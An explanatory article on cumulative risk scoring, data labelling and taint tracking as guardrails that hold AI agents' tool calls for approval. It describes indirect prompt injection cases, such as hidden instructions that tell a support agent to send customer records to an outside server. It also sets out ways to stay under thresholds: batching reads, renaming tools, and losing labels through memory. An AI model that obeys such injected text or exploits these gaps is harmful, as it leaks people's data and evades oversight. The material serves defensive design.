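# Cumulative risk scores that trigger approvals for AI agents

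## What a cumulative risk score is and why one call at a time is not enough

A cumulative risk score is a running total that a security check keeps while an AI agent works. Each action adds points, and it adds more if it uses a powerful tool or handles sensitive data. Once the total passes a set limit, the check stops risky actions until a person or a second check approves them. The score is mainly meant to catch slow exfiltration, which is moving data out of an organisation in many small steps that each look permissible. Security engineers kept similar totals for classified documents and web traffic long before AI agents existed, and researchers revived the idea for agents in 2026.

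### Agents, tool calls and the check between them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling outside functions, known as tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the surrounding software gives the model a list of available tools, the model outputs a structured request, and the software runs the request and returns the result. That result can influence the model's next step. Each request is a tool call, whether it reads a file or sends an email. The paper's definition deliberately includes both low-risk reads and consequential writes, which suits a cumulative score because a leak begins with a read.

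The weak point of the cycle is the result that comes back. A model receives its instructions as text, and web pages, files and emails are text too. An attacker can hide instructions in such content and redirect the agent without having access to it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to process a price quote and send an acknowledgement. The quote contains a hidden instruction to email a copy to an outside "auditor", and an agent that follows it leaks the document while carrying out the user's request.

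How much damage follows depends on what else the agent can do. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, who say the danger comes from a single agent having access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. They recommend that no single component have all three. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow for a customer-support agent, whose job is to read messages from strangers, look up their records and write back.

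The guardrail therefore goes between the model and the tools. The model's output counts as a proposal, and separate software decides whether the call runs. Surapani and colleagues accept that training a model to refuse bad requests reduces the number of bad proposals, but they point out that a trained refusal is only probable and leaves no record of a policy decision. They list six places to put a check: beside the model, in the runtime that plans and dispatches the steps, in a wrapper around each tool, in a gateway or tool server, at the operating system's sandbox, and inside the service that finally receives the request. Checks closer to the service have less information about the task but more power to enforce a decision.

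A running total limits where the check can be placed. A check inside the email service has a record of the email and the credential used to send it, but not of the customer records the agent read elsewhere a minute earlier. The total has to be kept at a point that every call passes through, which in practice means the runtime or a shared gateway. If a call takes another route, it isn't added to the score, and the score is too low for every later call.

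At that point the check can let a call run, block it, or hold it. A hold pauses the call before it runs, and an approval is the decision to end the pause and let the call run. Usually a person gives the approval, but a second automated check can too. Holding every call would make the agent useless, so the designer chooses which calls the check may hold. These calls are named guarded actions, and external sends and irreversible writes are the obvious candidates.

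### The basic rule

Most guardrails for agents use per-action rules, which apply to each tool call separately. A rule might allow a certain tool, block a certain recipient, or cap each transfer at $200. Such rules work well when someone can decide the right answer in advance. If the user named one recipient, a rule that permits only that address blocks the first attempt to email the "auditor", so no cumulative score is needed.

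Checks that judge one call at a time cannot catch harm that comes from a sequence of calls. Du and colleagues describe an injected log entry that induces an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart that service, and every restart satisfies the rule, yet the service stays down. For data leaks, the pair of steps that matters most comes from Surapani and colleagues: an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, and neither step is forbidden on its own. They compare this to an old database problem, in which a series of queries that each look safe can together reveal a protected fact. They set seven requirements for authorising agents and single out limits on aggregation as one that existing mechanisms do not meet.

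A cumulative score adds memory to the check. It works like this:

1. Before a tool call runs, the check works out its points: a number for what the tool can do, plus a number for how sensitive the data is.
2. It adds those points to the total for the session so far.
3. If the call is a guarded action and would take the total above the threshold, the check holds it. Otherwise the call runs.

The check holds a guarded action when S + p > T, where S is the total so far, p is the points for the proposed call and T is the threshold. Unguarded calls always run, but they still add their points to the total. An agent can therefore go far past the threshold by reading, and the check will then hold its next attempt to send something out.

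A data label marks how sensitive data is: public, internal, confidential or restricted. A read adds to the risk score according to the label of the data it returns. A send is harder to score because the agent may have summarised, translated or encoded a record, so the check often cannot tell what the message contains. The rule used here scores an external send by the high-water mark, the most sensitive label the agent has read so far in the session, without inspecting the message. This overstates the risk when an agent has read one confidential record and then sends out something harmless, as in the next example.

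Scoring actions this way has a small practical benefit. A record's label may be available only after the read returns, but the high-water mark is always available before a send. The check can therefore score a guarded action when it has to decide whether to allow it.

### A support agent in two sessions

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent with four tools. Searching documents adds 1 point, reading a customer record adds 2, an external web request adds 3 and an external email adds 5. Of the four data labels, this example uses only public, which adds 0 points, and confidential, which adds 3. The documents are public and the customer records are confidential. The threshold is 20, and the guarded actions are the two external sends, the email and the web request. A web request counts as a send because its address or the form it submits can carry data out.

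In the first session, a customer asks about a refund. The agent searches the help pages six times, reads the customer's record and emails an answer. In the second session, a message in the ticket queue contains a hidden instruction to read a customer record, send its contents to an outside server in a web request, and repeat this with the next customer.

| Session | Tool call | Points | Running total |
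|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ticket | Six searches, public | 6 × (1 + 0) | 6 |
| | Read one customer record | 2 + 3 | 11 |
| | Email to the customer | 5 + 3 | 19: runs |
| Slow leak | Read first record | 2 + 3 | 5 |
| | Web request with first record | 3 + 3 | 11: runs |
| | Read second record | 2 + 3 | 16 |
| | Web request with second record | 3 + 3 | 22: hold |

The normal ticket ends with a score of 19 and needs no approval. The slow leak reaches 22 on its second send, and the check holds that request, but one record has already left.

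A per-action rule that permits the first web request of the leak also permits the second and the two-hundredth, because nothing about the request has changed. Requiring approval for every external send would catch the leak at the first record, but it would also require approval for every ordinary reply to a customer, and Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically. A list of permitted web destinations would work better, provided the company can write one and the attacker can't receive data through a site on it.

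The numbers also show that the score limits the loss but does not prevent it entirely. An attacker who batches the work does slightly better than the one in the table. Two reads and a single web request come to 16, so two records are gone before any hold. Three reads and a request come to 21, which triggers a hold. With these point values and one record per read, an attacker can use web requests to take at most two records out of one session without an approval.

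The score also doesn't account for where a message goes. If an injected instruction changes the recipient in the normal ticket to a stranger, the total is still 19 and the agent emails them the customer's record. A per-action rule on recipients would have stopped the email, so the support agent needs such a rule as well as the score. Surapani and colleagues would keep these prohibitions separate from the score. A fixed rule would forbid what must never happen without explicit approval, and the score would decide only whether an otherwise permitted action needs an extra step.

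The check is just as close to making the opposite error. If the agent had needed two more searches to find the refund policy on this routine ticket, for a total of eight, the score would have reached 21 at the email and the check would have held it. This would be a false hold, meaning a hold on legitimate work.

### Forerunners

The idea of spending risk from a limited supply comes from an argument about secrecy in the American military. In 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the Department of Defense's classification system and found that it kept information from people who needed it, some of whom had stopped using the system. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel called minimising risk "the wrong metric". It proposed first deciding how many secret and how many top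 secret documents could acceptably be lost each year, and what probability of a given source being compromised was tolerable. None of these limits could be zero, because every operation carries some risk. The system should then share information until it reached them.

The Washington Times (2004) reported that the panel also wanted decisions to rest on the risk of each transaction instead of a level stamped on the document. Showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing them a paper copy. Assigning points to tools follows the same principle, since a search and an email get different points even when both involve the same text. By the panel's reasoning about limits, a support session that ends at 19 out of 20 has gone well, because the threshold is the amount of risk the company has agreed to take.

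JASON suggested measuring risk in access tokens, with one token equal to the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance on-screen access to one document for one day. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007), Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues from IBM and the US Department of Defense pointed out that JASON gave no general way to work out how many tokens other kinds of access should require, and they offered a formula. They defined the risk of a read as the value of the information multiplied by the probability of unauthorised disclosure. Value grows exponentially with the sensitivity level. Probability depends partly on the gap between the document's level and the reader's clearance. In their example table, the chance that a person cleared to level 5 gives in to temptation and leaks a document is about 6% for a level-5 document, 27% at level 6 and practically 100% at level 7. They admitted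 that such probabilities are guesses, but added that every access decision is a guess, including those that look like firm rules.

Two boundaries divide their scale of risk. Below the soft boundary the system allows access, and above the hard boundary it refuses. In between, it can allow access with precautions such as closer auditing, or count the risk against the user. In the prototype, built for an IBM data-analysis system called System S, the organisation fixed the total risk it would accept and divided it among its staff as personal budgets. Each query reduced the user's budget by the query's risk, which works like the support agent's total but counts down instead of up.

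Cheng and colleagues also saw that a budget could help with aggregation, in which a sequence of permitted reads yields a collection more sensitive than any item in it. Since each access carries some risk, they wrote, "multiple accesses should accumulate risk", but they left the details to future research. They applied the scheme only to people. Programs in System S remained under a stricter, non-numerical rule that never let them read above their level. The 2007 design did not have to deal with AI agents, which are programs that choose their own next step and read instructions from strangers.

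Web security also uses running totals. The OWASP Core Rule Set is a widely used collection of rules for web application firewalls, which inspect the traffic to and from a website. In its anomaly-scoring mode, a rule that matches something suspicious adds points to a total instead of blocking the traffic itself, and a separate step compares the total with a threshold. LevelBlue's *Advanced topic of the week traditional vs. anomaly scoring detection modes* explains this design by noting that several low-severity alerts together may justify a block when one alone may not.

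Core Rule Set's documentation page *Anomaly Scoring* lists the default values. A critical match adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. Requests and responses have separate totals, with a threshold of 5 for incoming requests and 4 for outgoing responses. The firewall blocks when the total reaches the threshold, so one critical match, or a warning plus a notice, is enough to block a request. The support agent, by contrast, can still send when its total is exactly 20.

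The firewall's score differs from an agent's in two ways. The firewall adds points only for signs of an attack, so a clean request scores nothing. The support agent's score rises even with ordinary work, because every step in a slow leak is ordinary work. The firewall's total also covers only one request and its response, and the next request starts from zero. An attacker who extracts data through a hundred unremarkable requests therefore never builds up a score. To catch that, the total has to carry over from call to call, and an agent's session is the natural first choice for how long to keep it.

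These ideas about risk budgets were rarely put into practice for human users. Du and colleagues, who work at the AI company Perplexity and at Purdue and Rutgers universities, suggest this is because conventional permissions worked well enough for people, who act slowly, mostly mean well and have something to lose if an audit catches them. An agent acts at machine speed, and punishment does not deter it. The paper by Du and colleagues revives the approach as quantitative risk-based access control, crediting both JASON and Cheng and colleagues. Their system, RATION, keeps separate counts of tool calls, write actions and text processed, while the support agent has a single points total. *FinHarness* (2026), another design from the same year, is closer to a points system. It gives each of a finance agent's tool calls a risk score and uses the last five scores to decide whether a cheaper or a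 more capable model should check the next step.

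## Giving points to tool calls

Someone first has to write a point table that lists how many points each kind of tool call adds to the score. The support agent's table runs from 1 point for a document search to 5 for an external email, with 3 more for confidential data. Designers of published systems similarly sort tools into a few grades of severity and give each grade a number. The numbers are usually harder to defend than the grades.

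### What makes one call riskier than another

Most scoring tables first separate calls that read from calls that write, meaning those that change a record, move money or send a message. Reads change nothing, but a guardrail against leaks still has to add points for reads of sensitive data.

Among writes, it matters whether anyone can undo the call. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes risk scores for a bank's agents and gives a reversible write, such as a draft, half the weight of an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer. Many actions fall between those two. *POLAR* (2026) treats a call with an exact inverse as fully reversible and a call whose effects someone can make up for only at a loss as partly reversible. Some calls count as reversible only while a condition holds. A call with an external side effect, such as an email to a customer, gets zero for reversibility.

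Tables also give more points to calls that reach outside the organisation. Narayanan and Nagaraj give a tool that reads from an external service twice the weight of one that reads internal data. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) multiply a call's points by 1.8 if its arguments contain an email address or a web address outside the company.

The scope of a call is how much it affects at once. *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rates a tool higher if its misuse could disrupt a whole organisation instead of one user. For leaks, scope mostly means the number of records. A read adds 5 points to the support agent's score, on the assumption that it returns one customer. If one query can return 200 customers, the agent can read them all for 5 points and send them out in a single web request for 6, which totals 11 and is far below the threshold of 20.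 Reads should therefore add points per record or per small batch.

These properties also show a weakness in the example table. A web request can send a customer record to a stranger's server just as irreversibly as an email can, yet the table gives it fewer points. The lower number suits a request that only fetches a courier's tracking page. The same tool makes both kinds of request, and only the arguments of the call distinguish them.

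A company already has much of the information it needs for a table. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) suggests taking a tool's score from the inventory of IT systems, from data labels or from an analysis of business impact. Xia and colleagues use a language model to score every tool in advance and store the results, so the check only needs to look them up.

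### Four published tables

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) sets out a scoring formula for software that approves or refuses agents' requests. The formula gives each request a score from 0 to 100 by adding five factors and capping the total at 100.

| Factor | Example values |
|---|---|
| Capability | Any read 0; a payment 35 |
| Resource | Public 0; sensitive 15; restricted 45 |
| Context | Request from outside the company network 20; outside working hours 15 |
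| History over 24 hours | A recent denial 20; unusual frequency 15 |
| Anomaly | Up to 30 for repeated patterns |

At the standard setting, the software runs requests that score 39 or below, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a person for approval, and refuses those that score 70 or above. A payment from a sensitive account scores 35 + 15 = 50, so a person has to approve it. A payment from a restricted account scores 80, so the software refuses it. Reading restricted data scores 45 and needs approval, even though the read itself adds no points. The history and anomaly factors already raise the scores of repeated requests, so a guardrail that also keeps a running total should leave those two factors out to avoid counting the same repetition twice.

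The other three tables are simpler. *FinHarness* sorts its finance tools into four permission tiers, worth 0.10 for reading, 0.30 for recommending, 0.55 for writing and 0.80 for overriding. Narayanan and Nagaraj use weights of 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading from an external service, 2.5 for a reversible write and 5 for an irreversible one. Their weights apply to the tools an agent has registered, regardless of how often it calls them.

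*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) grades tools from 1 to 5 to help decide which ones an agent gets to see. Level 1 is for read-only tools with no sensitive access, and level 2 is for minor reversible actions. Level 3 is for access to sensitive data or lasting writes. Level 4 is for irreversible actions and security controls, and level 5 is for large-scale harm or severe loss of privacy.

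Three language models graded 6,108 tools from their names and descriptions. Li and colleagues kept the grade if all three agreed and took the median if the votes differed by one level. They reviewed the tool themselves if the votes were two or more levels apart, which happened for 777 tools. Agreement depended heavily on how well the descriptions were written. The models were unanimous on 84.4% of tools in a collection with standardised descriptions, but on only 45.7% in a collection with vaguer ones. A company can improve its grades with little effort by rewriting its tool descriptions before grading.

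The four tables agree fairly well on which actions are worse. They disagree widely about how much worse, as the last column here shows.

| Source | Mildest | Gravest | Mildest items that equal one gravest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez | Read public data: 0 | Pay from a restricted account: 80 | No number is enough |
| *FinHarness* | Read: 0.10 | Override: 0.80 | 8 |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Internal read: 0.5 | Irreversible write: 5 | 10 |
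| Li and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 5 | 5 |

Li and colleagues later rescale their levels to run from 0 to 1 so that they can train a model on them. Level 1 becomes 0, which changes the answer in the last column from five to "no number is enough", although no tool has been reassessed.

### Why the points do not add up like measurements

Numbers like these are ordinal, meaning they record an order but not the distances between steps. *FinHarness* describes its values as "manually specified severity priors, not fitted parameters". The designers can defend ranking a write as worse than a read, but they have no measurement showing that it is 5.5 times worse. Turning words into numbers can also hide differences that matter. In a grading scheme printed in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent gets 1 for either a "likely mild risk" or a "possible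 severe risk".

This does little harm while the check only compares calls, but it matters once the check adds up their points. Suppose the support company gives an email 9 points instead of 5. The four tools stay in the same order, but the normal ticket now ends at 23, while the slow leak still reaches 22 at its second web request. Any threshold low enough to hold that request would also hold the ordinary reply to a customer.

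Adding up points also lets many harmless items outweigh one serious item, which Narayanan and Nagaraj call the dominance problem. In the simplest version of their score, an agent's risk is its possible impact, from 1 to 10, multiplied by its autonomy, from 1 to 5, plus the weights of all its tools. Their example is an agent that indexes documents with 60 tools that only read internal data. Its impact of 2 and autonomy of 1 give it 2 points, and its tools add 30, so it scores 32. An agent that appraises collateral scores only 29, even though its impact is 7.

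They fix this by capping the total tool weight at 20 and multiplying it by 0.4, while multiplying the impact-and-autonomy part by 0.6. The indexing agent's score drops to 9.2, and the collateral agent scores 15.8. Tools can now add at most 8 points and the middle risk tier starts at 15.2, so a large toolset cannot lift an agent out of the lowest tier by itself. It can still move an agent near the boundary into the middle tier. Without its tools, the collateral agent would score 12.6 and fall into the lowest tier.

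The support agent has the same problem with calls instead of tools. Twenty searches of public help pages are enough to reach the threshold. The company could cap the points from public searches at 6 per session, or it could follow Fernandez and assign no points to reading public data. If searches add no points, the normal ticket's score falls from 19 to 13 while the slow leak's stays at 22, so the gap between them grows from 3 points to 9.

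The cap should not extend to confidential reads or external sends, because an agent may leak a customer database through sixty small sends. The cap is appropriate for cases like a bank's indexing agent, which is not made dangerous by having sixty read-only tools.

### Scoring the arguments and the command

Fernandez ran a short test that shows the problem with scoring tool calls without using their arguments. A language model with a money-transfer tool read a hidden instruction and tried to send 9,999 to an attacker's account. The request scored 80 and the software refused it. Later the model tried a legitimate transfer of $50 to a savings account, which also scored 80. The formula used only the type of action and the class of account, not the amount, and the test put every account in the restricted class. Fernandez notes that a real deployment would class the savings account as sensitive,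 which would lower the score to 50 and send the transfer to a person.

*FinHarness* does score arguments. A large amount adds 0.40, text that looks like an injected instruction adds 0.35 and a high-risk product code adds 0.25, up to a limit of 0.70. The support agent's scoring could similarly add, say, 6 extra points to an email when the address does not match the one on the customer's record. In the normal ticket, the agent has 11 points before the email, so an email to a stranger would bring the total to 25 and the check would hold it. But if the agent skips the searches and goes straight to the record, the total is only 19 and the email goes out. Extra points make a hold more likely but do not guarantee one, so the agent still needs its per-action rule on recipients.

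Scoring a tool call by the tool's name is a poor substitute for scoring it by its arguments. Pan and colleagues look for warning words in the name, and two matches put the call in the critical class, which starts at 12 points. A tool called `send_email` contains both "send" and "email". If the same tool were called `reply_to_customer`, it would match none of their published examples and would normally start at 2.

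A shell's name is the least informative of any tool's, because a shell runs whatever command the agent types. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) lists the shell tool's side effects as "anything the command does". *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a shell to run tests. The same access lets the agent make outbound network calls, and every command can read the passwords and keys stored in its environment. A single point value for the shell would be too low for the network calls or too high for the tests.

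*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each shell command instead. Commands that only read, such as `ls` and `cat`, get 0. Local writes get 0.15, unfamiliar commands 0.35, network transfers 0.40, permission changes 0.75 and destructive commands 1.00. A separate score depends on the file and whether the command reads or writes it. Reading a system settings file gets 0.10 and writing to it gets 0.70, while reading or writing a file of stored credentials gets 0.85.

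A guardrail against leaks cannot use those numbers unchanged. Reading a customer list from the agent's own working folder scores 0 for both the command and the location, so the points have to come from the data label.

A single command can also contain others. *Sema Code* (2026) splits a compound command into its parts and permits it only if every part begins with an approved command. Points should also be assigned part by part, so a line that reads a customer file and pipes it into a network transfer gets points for both the read and the transfer. If the check cannot determine what a command does, it should score the command as the worst case. Liu and colleagues refuse a command outright when their parser fails on it and the text contains high-risk words.

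### Adding, taking the maximum or multiplying

A tool call usually gets several scores, and the check has to combine them. The support agent's email gets 5 points for the tool. For data, it gets 0 points if the agent has read only public documents and 3 if the agent has read a confidential record.

| Method | Only public data read | Confidential record read |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 5 | 8 |
| Take the maximum | 5 | 5 |
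| Multiply | 0 | 15 |

The maximum has one advantage for ordinal grades. If all the properties use the same scale, it depends only on the order of the grades, so the distances between them cannot change which call ranks higher. The disadvantage is that smaller risks don't affect the score. The email scores 5 whether or not the agent has read a customer's record. *FinHarness* takes the maximum across its tool checks, so a large amount, at 0.40, adds nothing to a write that already has 0.55.

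Fleming and colleagues call the maximum a "simple, conservative choice" for scoring a whole task. In their example, a task that changes a firewall (9.5) and restores a database (7.0) scores 9.5. The maximum is more conservative than an average, which would dilute the firewall change, but less conservative than a sum. Another of their tasks, which reads sales leads (3.0) and posts to a chat channel (2.0), scores 3.0. That task is harmless because the agent posts only a count, but a read followed by a send can also leak data, and the maximum adds nothing for the combination.

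Xia and colleagues add scores within each call and then take the maximum across calls, reasoning that one dangerous call makes the whole plan dangerous. This works for a plan with one dangerous step, but two hundred small sends that slowly leak data would score the same as one.

Multiplying makes sense when one number is a probability and the other is a loss, as in the risk formula by Cheng and colleagues, but grades of severity are neither. If any grade is zero, the product is also zero, so an email that sends a confidential file gets no points if the file is mislabeled "public".

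Pan and colleagues avoid zeros by using factors near or above 1. Under their rules, an email to an outside address through `send_email` gets 12 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 39 points, before any increase for personal data. An ordinary read-only lookup gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points. A language model's assessment then adjusts these figures. The email gets nearly a hundred times as many points as the lookup, and a mistake in any one factor changes the result in proportion. Renaming the tool so that it starts at 2 instead of 12 would cut the email's score to about 6.5.

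Adding is the best default for a cumulative score, mainly because a reviewer can trace every point to a reason. But a weighted sum can understate a single grave signal. Liu and colleagues use such a sum, which they call "an auditable risk heuristic, not a learned probability", and refuse a command when its score reaches 0.35. If an agent reads a file of cloud credentials and nothing else looks suspicious, the file's 0.85 shrinks to 0.255 after weighting, which is too low for a refusal. They therefore have a separate rule that refuses any borderline command touching such a file. The support agent's per-action rules would serve the same purpose. If two signals describe the same fact, only the higher one should count.

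### Checking the table against twenty real calls

The data's owners should review the table before it goes into use. Li and colleagues had a researcher grade 150 of their tools without seeing the released grades. The two sets of grades matched exactly for 60.0% of tools and were within one level for 77.3%. The larger disagreements were mostly about tools whose access to personal, financial or health data was loosely described, which the researcher graded more strictly. A leak guardrail depends on grading these tools correctly, so grades from language models are only a first draft.

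One way to test the point table is to take twenty real calls from the agent's logs and sort them by points. The sample should include low-point calls, high-point calls and several calls to the same tool with different arguments. The data owners, such as the head of customer support and the privacy officer, then rank the same calls by how much they would mind each one running without review. They should do this before seeing the points. If a call is much higher on their list than on the list sorted by points, the usual cause is a wrong data label, an argument missing from the table or a tool that does two jobs.

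Because the score adds up points, the owners need to agree on how much worse one call is than another, as well as on the order. In the support agent's table, eight reads of a customer record total 40 points, the same as five emails sent afterwards. An owner may agree that the email is worse than the read but consider it ten times worse, in which case the points need to change even though the order is right.

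## Labelling sensitive data and adding it to the score

The check adds 3 points to the support agent's score when a tool call involves confidential data, so that data needs a label first. The label also has to carry over to anything derived from the original record. When a model summarises a customer's file, for example, the summary is new text that no database has labelled.

### Where labels come from

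The best source of sensitivity labels is usually the system that already stores the data. An email has a sender and recipients, and a shared document has a list of people who may open it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a defence based on this kind of metadata. Before the agent starts work, FlowSeal registers each sensitive record with its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. The agent's model does not decide what counts as sensitive, so an attacker cannot change the labels by manipulating the model. However, metadata can miss sensitive content inside a record. For example, a ticket that all staff may open can include a bank statement that the customer pasted in.

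A second option is to label data according to the tool that returned it. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) put a small piece of software called a wrapper around each tool to label data as the tool reads it. The wrapper can label each field separately, so an email's date and body can have different labels. A simpler wrapper gives everything from one tool the same label. If it marks the whole customer database confidential, the shop opening hours stored there become confidential too, and a medical complaint in the notes field gets no more protection than a delivery address.

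Pattern matching looks for data with a fixed shape, such as card numbers and access keys. It takes little compute, but it can flag an order number of the right length as a card number. It also works poorly on text that an agent has rewritten because, as Shim and colleagues argue, patterns miss paraphrased information. They also argue that comparing texts by numerical similarity fails when the output is short or restructured.

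A classifier model can recognise sensitive content that has no fixed format. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and rules about tools to assign labels from a fixed list of seven, including one for sensitive reads and one for access to credentials. The model must cite evidence for each label. The same request can still get different labels on different runs, and a classifier that reads untrusted text is exposed to instructions hidden in it. SafeFlow had false positive rates of 4.6% to 7.2% on four benchmarks, though these figures cover the whole defence, not just its labels.

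A company can combine these sources by using the most sensitive label that any of them assigns. Pattern matching and classifiers may raise a label, but only the data's owner may lower it. Similarly, nothing SafeFlow's model writes can remove a label. Using the most sensitive label causes more false holds, because one source's overestimate is enough to raise the label.

### How a label follows data through the agent

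When a tool returns a customer record, the agent's software adds it to the conversation history, which the model receives again at every step. If the model then writes an email, nobody can reliably tell which parts of the history it used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this as an open research problem, because a language model mixes all its inputs. It is safest to assume that anything the model writes carries the most sensitive label of any data it has received, so the support agent's score uses the high-water mark.

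Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, turned this assumption into a planner, the part of an agent that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. Their basic version uses taint tracking, which means that labels spread from data to everything derived from it:

1. The planner adds each tool result to the history and updates the history's label to old label ⊔ new label. The symbol ⊔ stands for a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both.
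2. The model reads the history and proposes a tool call. The call and all its arguments inherit the history's label.
3. The software checks the call against a policy before running it. For a send, everyone who will receive the data must have permission to read it.
4. If the call passes, it runs, and its result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and whatever the tool read. If the call fails, it does not run.

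With four ordered labels, the join of two labels is the higher one, so internal ⊔ confidential = confidential. A label can also be a set of permitted readers, and the join is then the readers common to both sets. This is useful for the support agent, because its high-water mark is "confidential" whether it has read one customer's record or two. The staff and the first customer may read the first customer's record. Once the agent has also read a second customer's record, only the staff may read text drawn from both, so an email to either customer fails the check.

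The planner also tracks whether data came from a trusted source. A second policy blocks consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the history, which stops indirect prompt injection from steering them. The policy on readers limits where an injected instruction can send data, but it does not stop the injection itself.

Costa and colleagues tested the planner on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Using GPT-4o, they counted 152 successful injections without policy checks and none with them. But even without an attack, the checks cut task completion from 75.0% to 37.0% in the office environment and from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking, although completion hardly changed in travel.

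These losses probably overstate how much sensitivity labels reduce task completion, because the trust policy blocks so much. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which that policy prevents. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) found that completion on AgentDojo fell from 53.0% to 29.0% when they turned on both kinds of label, and they attribute the drop mainly to the trust checks.

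Costa and colleagues acknowledge that, even with taint tracking, an outsider who can observe which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about confidential data that none of the calls contain. Preventing this would require blocking almost every externally visible call after the agent reads confidential data. The score addresses a small part of the problem, because each external call adds points whatever it contains.

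A label can get lost when a tool reads and sends data in a single call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. The high-water mark before the call may still be "public", so a check based on it would allow the email. APPA therefore adds the label that the tool is expected to return before it checks the call, then checks the actual result before the model reads it. The support agent's score should likewise add the points for both the read and the send before such a call runs.

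Labels can also be lost when an agent saves data to memory. If an agent saves a summary of sensitive data on Monday and loads it in a new session on Tuesday, the high-water mark has reset to "public" and the summary looks harmless. SPA stores labels with results and restores them when a later task retrieves the data. Labels must also follow data passed to helper agents. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) keeps labels on messages between an agent's processes so that passing data through a helper cannot remove them.

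### Label explosion

Under the safe assumption, once an agent has read one confidential item, everything it writes afterwards counts as confidential, even a link to a public help page. This problem is called label explosion or label creep.

Suppose the support agent reads a customer's record (5 points), emails an answer (8) and then sends a second email that contains only a help link. The second email also adds 8 points, which brings the total to 21, and the check holds the email. If the check could detect that the second email contained nothing from the record, it would add only 5 points. The total would then be 18, and the email would go out.

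*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a better arrangement of agents can reduce the share of tool calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one. The study simulated tasks of up to 20 calls divided among several agents, without using a language model. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents lowered the share in every arrangement tested. Using more agents also lowered it, but created more connections to monitor.

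Sending every message through a central coordinator increased the share of affected calls, because the coordinator picks up labels from everything it passes on. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, the share was about 5 percentage points higher than in the ideal arrangement. Even the ideal arrangement had some affected calls, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

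#### Keeping data out of the model's view

Costa and colleagues' full planner, FIDES, hides restricted data from the model to avoid raising the label. It stores a restricted tool result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, and the variable's contents keep their own label for the policy check. If the model needs a fact from the contents, a separate model without tools reads them, and the designer can limit its answer to something like yes or no.

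With policy checks on, FIDES completed 59.0% of office tasks and 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 37.0% and 37.5% for the basic planner. It did worse on travel tasks, completing 41.0% against the planner's 73.0%, partly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. Switching to OpenAI's o1 model raised the travel figure to 68%. In these tests FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, so the gains are only indirect evidence for a guardrail against leaks of confidential data.

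APPA instead lets an agent start a temporary copy of itself. The copy reads the sensitive material, returns a short answer in a fixed format and disappears, along with its history. With one model, the agent completed 88% of the tasks in a corporate benchmark, but only 56.5% without the copies. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that an answer in a fixed format can still be sensitive. An agent can reconstruct a whole record by asking enough yes-or-no questions, so each answer needs a label too.

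#### Narrower labels and a check on the outgoing text

Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected the output. Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method that identifies the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response needs only their labels, because the model received no other messages. *GIF* (2026) slightly alters the model's internal representation of each stretch of input and measures how much the output changes. This gives more fine-grained results, but a company that uses a model through an API usually cannot do it.

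Checking the outgoing text is easier to add to an existing agent. In FlowSeal, a separate language model receives the proposed message and the sensitive records the agent has read, and it answers only "safe" or "blocked". It checks for copied text, paraphrases and indirect hints. It does not receive the agent's conversation, so an attacker has fewer ways to influence it. In tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

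Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection, however, which is the main danger for the support agent. The agent's replies also have to contain customer data, so the check should determine whether a message reveals anything about someone other than its recipient.

The support company could use such a check to adjust the score instead of relying on the check alone. A "safe" result would remove the 3 points for confidential data but leave the points for the tool. The harmless second email would then go out with a score of 18. If an attacker fooled the check every time, three reads and one web request would score 15 + 3 = 18, so the attacker could get three records out in a session instead of two. That is an acceptable risk in exchange for fewer false holds.

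An agent can also avoid unnecessary reads. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the model fetched a list of Slack channels even though the task had already named the channel, and the list made its history untrusted for no benefit. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a planner that uses the label policies to choose its steps. It completed more tasks and needed less human oversight than earlier planners that enforced the same policies but didn't use them in planning.

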